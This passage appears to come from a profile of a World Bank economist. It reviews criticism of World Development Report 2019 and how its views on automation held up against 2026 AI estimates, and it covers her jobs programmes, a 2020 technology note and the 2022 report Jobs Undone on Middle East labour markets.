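The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, objected mainly to the combination of policies. It warned that deregulated labour markets with only minimal assistance and insurance "would have high human and economic costs", as the Bretton Woods Project reported. The ITUC added that the plan shifted the cost of protection from employers to the state and relied heavily on VAT, which takes a larger share of income from the poor. Rutkowski said the aim was social protection that is "universal and not linked to one employer". The two sides' stated positions are closer than they sound, because the team wanted protection in place before governments loosened labour rules. But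 a finance minister could easily loosen the rules, which costs little, and postpone the protection. The ITUC was also right that the plan relied heavily on VAT, which the team expected to provide much of the money.

The gender experts Shahra Razavi and Silke Staab criticized the report for leaving out unpaid care, even though human capital starts with raising children. In *For a Future of Work with Dignity* (2019), Anner, Pons-Vignon and Rani argued that the report treated technological change as essentially benign and left workers to adapt to it.

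The open drafting did not satisfy the unions either. Bakvis wrote that the team refused to meet a delegation of 38 union economists and officials who came to Washington in March 2018. Six global unions and more than 80 civil society groups, think tanks and academics later asked the Bank to rewrite the report, complaining in a letter of a "narrow, cherry-picked consultation approach" (ITUC, 2018). In their post, Djankov and Saliola had told readers, "We are listening and revising." The change on zero-hours contracts suggests that they were, at least on some points.

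### The judgement on speed, eight years later

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) returned to the subject of technology, focusing on artificial intelligence. Gaurav Nayyar directed it, and the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026 Team Members* (2026) does not list Saliola. Her and Djankov's claim about slow change has held up poorly. In the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), the Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, said that AI was spreading faster than electricity or the internet had. AI also now performs non-routine cognitive tasks, which the 2019 team expected to be hard to automate. The Bank estimates that generative AI puts 14.2 percent of jobs in high-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 4.5 percent in low- and middle-income countries. Early disruption has been concentrated in knowledge-intensive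 services, according to EconoTimes' *World Bank Says Local Readiness Will Shape AI Gains in Developing Economies* (2026), so training for analytical work is a less reliable defence than it seemed in 2018.

The broader claim, that technology would not reduce employment overall, has held up better so far in developing countries. The World Bank found that employment there has grown in the sectors most exposed to AI, although other causes may explain the growth. It is not yet clear whether new kinds of work will keep pace. The 2019 proposal to cushion the change with a social minimum in countries that collect little tax is also untested. The third case in the invented example is the most worrying. If AI takes over tasks within a few years and new ones take a decade to appear, many people could lose their jobs even if the 2019 team is right about the long run.

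## Jobs programmes and private-sector policy, 2019 to 2026

After World Development Report 2019, Saliola kept working on employment but moved closer to the Bank's lending. She was a Lead Economist in the Jobs Group, the Bank's unit for employment policy, and then became its Manager, probably after May 2022, when the World Bank (2022) still called her a Lead Economist. She later moved to the Finance, Competitiveness and Innovation Global Practice, the department for private business and financial policy, as Advisor and Lead Economist.

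### A fund for jobs, and the trouble with counting them

From 2019 to 2023 Saliola managed the Jobs Umbrella Multi-Donor Trust Fund, which financed 103 grants in 40 countries, according to the World Bank. The Bank administered the fund, which pooled money from several governments, including Britain, Norway, Germany, Austria, Italy and Sweden.

One grant paid for a pilot in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, a Pakistani province of 20 million people, about half of them under 30. The Bank then planned a larger project there, with offices for outsourcing companies, an online platform to match trained young people with work, and shared workspaces open to women. The fund also supported farming projects in Malawi and Chad, and research on robots and trade.

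Alongside the fund, she led a programme called Supporting Effective Jobs Lending at Scale. According to the World Bank, the programme was meant to evaluate how the Bank's lending affects jobs and to make that lending more effective. The Bank describes it as the first programme to build job effects into lending across the whole World Bank Group.

It is hard to measure how many jobs a project creates. The Bank credits a technology project in Armenia with creating 12,685 jobs, but a count like that includes people who would have found work anyway. If a loan helps some firms hire 1,000 people, but they would have hired 600 of them without it and their competitors lose 150 workers as a result, the real gain is 250 jobs. The count can also be too low. A new road may employ 200 builders for a year and then lead to many more jobs by letting factories reach a port.

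The Bank has published little about what the programme achieved. By July 2026 it had made job creation a goal of every World Bank Group project, but it is unclear how much Saliola's programme contributed to that change.

As a Lead Economist, she also coordinated the Bank's relationship with the G20 Employment Working Group, where officials from major economies prepare the meetings of their labour ministers.

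### Technology and the pandemic

In April 2020 Saliola returned to the subject of the 2019 report in a short guide for people who design jobs projects, the World Bank's *Adapting Jobs Policies and Programs in the Face of Accelerated Technological Change*. She prepared it with Asif Islam, her co-author on procurement, and with input from Hernan Winkler, an economist who had studied automation in the United States and Mexico. (The credits spell his name "Winker".)

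Much of the note repeats the 2019 report, but it adds research on how automation in rich countries affects poorer ones. One study found that robots make firms in rich countries more competitive, which raises their demand for products from developing economies. Another, which Winkler co-wrote, found that robots in the United States reduced Mexico's exports there but found no effect on labour markets.

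A third study found that developing countries had more routine manual jobs, which machines could take over, while rich countries had more jobs that required non-routine thinking. Developing countries therefore looked more exposed to automation. The Bank's 2026 estimates for generative AI instead show rich countries as more exposed, probably because AI is better at office work than at manual work.

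The 2020 note also puts more emphasis on how fast technology is changing. In 2018 Saliola and Djankov had written that technological change was slower than people believed. The note has "accelerated" in its title and opens with the fear of a jobless economy. It cites Foxconn, the electronics assembler, which adopted robots and shrank from 1.3 million workers in 2012 to 873,467 in 2016. The two positions are compatible, since change can speed up and still be slower than people believe.

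Saliola and Islam recommended much the same reforms as the 2019 report, along with equal access for women to skills, technology and finance. They supported these recommendations with results from programmes. In Togo, training informal business owners to show initiative and set goals raised their profits by 30 percent after two years, far more than ordinary business training did. In Jamaica, early stimulation for infants and toddlers raised their later earnings by 25 percent. The note also reports a return of $6–17 for each dollar spent on early childhood programmes in Sierra Leone, but this figure is doubtful because the study cited for it is, judging by its title, about public works for young people.

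In the poorest fifth of countries, only 18 percent of people had social assistance and 2 percent had social insurance, so social protection needed to expand. Egypt had widened coverage through its Takaful and Karama cash transfers, which reached 2.26 million households and reduced poverty among recipients by 12 percentage points.

The note suggests that unemployment benefits could replace severance pay. Severance makes dismissals expensive for employers and does nothing for people without a formal contract. Saliola and Islam added that lower labour costs could discourage automation.

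Near the end, however, they endorse an idea from WDR 2013, that good labour regulation lies on a broad plateau between a cliff of too little and a cliff of too much. They then admit that it is "currently not possible to provide actionable policy guidance" on where the cliffs are. This is a serious gap, because the note recommends loosening the rules but a minister could not use it to find out whether their country's rules were too strict. Saliola and Islam also observe that informality had stayed high even though business regulation had improved, a point the ITUC had made against the 2019 report.

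Saliola led a separate paper on employment after the pandemic. It appears as "The Future of Jobs after COVID-19" in an earlier version of her World Bank biography and as the Jobs after Covid position paper in later ones. It seems to have circulated little in public, and her views on the pandemic are hard to establish from other sources. In the press release for her next report, she called the pandemic an opportunity for "a resilient and inclusive recovery". But a World Bank feature on the same report attributes almost the same sentence to Ferid Belhaj, the Bank's vice president for the region, so the words may have come from a press office.

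### *Jobs Undone*

*Jobs Undone* (Islam, Moosa and Saliola, 2022) was her most substantial publication of these years. It examines why so many people in the Middle East and North Africa still lacked decent work a decade after the Arab Spring. The Bank published it as an institutional flagship, but under all three names.

Youth unemployment in the region was about 26 percent in 2019, the highest in the world, and women's labour force participation was the lowest, at 20 percent. The unemployment figure, if anything, understates the problem, because the International Labour Organization counts anyone who worked at least one hour in the reference period as employed.

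Employment in private firms grew by about 1 percent a year around 2016–2018, compared with 5 percent in middle-income economies. The European Investment Bank's *MENA Enterprise Survey Report Working Papers* put growth at about 1.4 percent over 2016–2019, still well below the rate in comparable countries.

The three economists drew on several kinds of data, which cover different places:

| Evidence | What it records | Economies |
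|---|---|---|
| Labour force surveys, 2000–2018 | Who works, and in what kind of job | Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Tunisia, West Bank and Gaza |
| Enterprise surveys, 2013 and 2018–2020 | Firms' hiring, investment and obstacles | Egypt, Jordan, Lebanon, Morocco, Tunisia, West Bank and Gaza |
| Product market rules | State ownership, price controls, special treatment | Egypt, Jordan, Kuwait, Morocco, Saudi Arabia, Tunisia, United Arab Emirates, West Bank and Gaza |
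| Tasks | What workers actually do | Egypt, Jordan, Tunisia and possibly others |

The details of the enterprise surveys come from the European Investment Bank's *Unlocking Sustainable Private Sector Growth in MENA*, which very probably describes the same two rounds. The second round covered more than 5,800 formal firms, and the two together allowed the first comparison over time in the region. The surveys left out the Gulf states.

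The team analysed the labour force surveys with a multinomial logit, the same type of model Saliola had used on Thai suppliers. According to the World Bank's *Jobs Undone*, the model related a person's age, sex, education, marital status and place of residence to their employment status, which could be public employment, formal or informal private wage work, work without a wage, unemployment, or being out of the labour force.

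#### Why firms don't hire

The central argument is about contestability, or how easily new firms can enter a market, compete with existing ones, and leave if they fail. Where contestability is low, established firms have little reason to improve or expand, and new firms that might have hired people never start.

Islam and his co-authors put much of the blame on state-owned enterprises, which often get tax breaks, subsidies and easier finance. In a hypothetical example, two equally efficient companies can each make a tonne of cement for $100, including $10 in tax and $10 in interest. The state-owned one pays no tax and half the interest, so its cost falls to $85. At a price of $90, it makes a profit, but its private rival would lose $10 on every tonne, so the rival closes or never opens.

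The new data on rules, which the team compared with data from 51 economies outside the region, showed many such advantages. Some state firms were exempt from competition laws, and some government agencies both regulated a market and operated in it. In Egypt, a 2001 decree barred regular flights at the same time as EgyptAir's.

In the enterprise surveys, few firms entered the market, few grew, and those that closed were not necessarily less productive than those that survived. Something other than performance therefore seems to determine which firms survive. If competition worked, weak firms would tend to close, and their workers and capital could go to better ones.

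Rules coded in eight economies cannot establish that state-owned enterprises cause the region's lack of dynamism, although the abstract of the World Bank's *Jobs Undone* states that new evidence "shows that the lack of dynamism is due to" them. The European Investment Bank emphasises finance instead, because many private firms in the region have little to do with banks. The seven young entrepreneurs whom the team profiled also had trouble with finance, as well as with taxes and social resistance to unusual careers. However, most of them ran digital businesses, where they would rarely have met a state-owned competitor.

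The World Bank's earlier study *Jobs or Privileges* focused on favours to politically connected firms. *Jobs Undone* also found that firms in the region tended to have political connections. If governments withdrew only the privileges of state firms, well-connected private firms might therefore take over the protected markets.

Economists also disagree about how competition affects workers. The World Bank's *What We're Reading about Jobs and Market Contestability*, a reading list that the Jobs Group published with the report, includes research in which deregulating product markets raises employment in heavily regulated countries. It also includes a model by Amable and Gatti in which more competition makes people change jobs more often and can reduce total employment, and one by Spector in which employment rises but real wages may fall. These results arise partly because protected firms can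 share their high profits with their staff. Blanchard and Giavazzi concluded that workers gain more as consumers than they lose in shared profits. But that gain does little for someone who loses a protected job, and a government has to deal with those people first.

#### What workers do

In Egypt, Jordan and Tunisia, workers in both the public and private sectors performed significantly fewer non-routine analytical and interpersonal tasks, such as solving unfamiliar problems or managing people. The region also relied on middle-skill occupations, which the World Bank defines to include clerks, sales staff, skilled farmers, craft workers and machine operators.

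Task data can show differences between jobs that share a title. One accountant may copy figures into a ledger while another advises a business owner on whether to expand. The authors thought that large public sectors might explain the reliance on middle-skill jobs. Employers also had trouble finding some skills. Tarek Talbi, a Tunisian executive, said that it was easy to find engineers but hard to find people who communicated well.

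Islam, Moosa and Saliola called the missing tasks "the jobs of the future". That forecast now looks as weak for analytical work as the similar one in the 2019 report, but it is more plausible for work that depends on dealing with people.

#### Reforms and their politics

The authors wanted governments to apply the same competition, procurement and tax laws to state and private firms, and to withdraw from sectors where private companies could do the work. They proposed replacing restrictive labour rules with social protection and employment programmes, much as the 2019 report had. They also called for an end to laws that keep women out of certain industries, limit their working hours or require a husband's permission to take a job.

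The United Arab Emirates had already removed its job restrictions on women in 2019. Across the region, firms managed by women had recently added jobs faster than firms managed by men, and were more likely to employ women. But few women ran firms, and those who did may have been unusually capable, so the comparison does not show how firms would perform if many more women led them.

The main difficulty with these reforms is that the governments that would have to make them own many of the firms that would lose out. The team knew this, and the World Bank recommended combining bold reforms with gradual ones and starting in new sectors, such as the digital and green economies, where fewer powerful companies would resist. This seems sensible for software but less promising for green energy, which depends on electricity grids that the state often controls. Reform also won't do much for the millions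 who need work if it stays in small new sectors.

*Jobs Undone* seems to have attracted much less public criticism than World Development Report 2019. The most relevant objection came a year before it, in a column on state-owned firms published by the Economic Research Forum (2021), a research network for the region. The column retells the economist Albert Hirschman's story of a state firm that lost customers to new competitors but did not improve. The firm invested little in changing how it did business, and its losses grew until the government came under pressure to rescue it. Opening a market can therefore be expensive if the state firm never has to face the consequences of its losses. The reforms in *Jobs Undone* partly meet this objection because they would end special financial support, but only if governments kept to them when a large employer was about to fail.

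The Bank examined the region's private sector again in *Shifting Gears* (Gatti, Onder and colleagues, 2025). Islam was a co-author, but Saliola was not.

### Her present post

The best evidence for Saliola's current position is her World Bank profile, which lists her as Advisor and Lead Economist in Finance, Competitiveness and Innovation in a copy from 29 July 2026. The text must date from 2023 or later, because it gives 2023 as the end of her time managing the jobs fund, but it may not be much newer, because it describes the Covid paper as recent. Several speakers at the Bank's July 2026 event on jobs had titles in a division called Prosperity, so the Bank may have reorganised her department since the profile was written.

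The profile also lists an "upcoming" Jobs Flagship under her leadership, meant to advise countries on how to move workers into more productive industries (structural transformation) while creating many jobs after the pandemic. The Bank does not seem to have published it. In the World Bank's *Daron Acemoglu on the Good-Jobs Imperative* (2026), the chief economist, Indermit Gill, introduced a study of global employment that may overlap with the flagship, but he credited the study to Tommy Chrimes, Kersten Stamm and Ayhan Kose.

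Saliola does not appear to have signed any statement on AI and jobs since 2023. Her latest signed work mainly about technology and employment seems to be the April 2020 note, published more than two years before ChatGPT was released.
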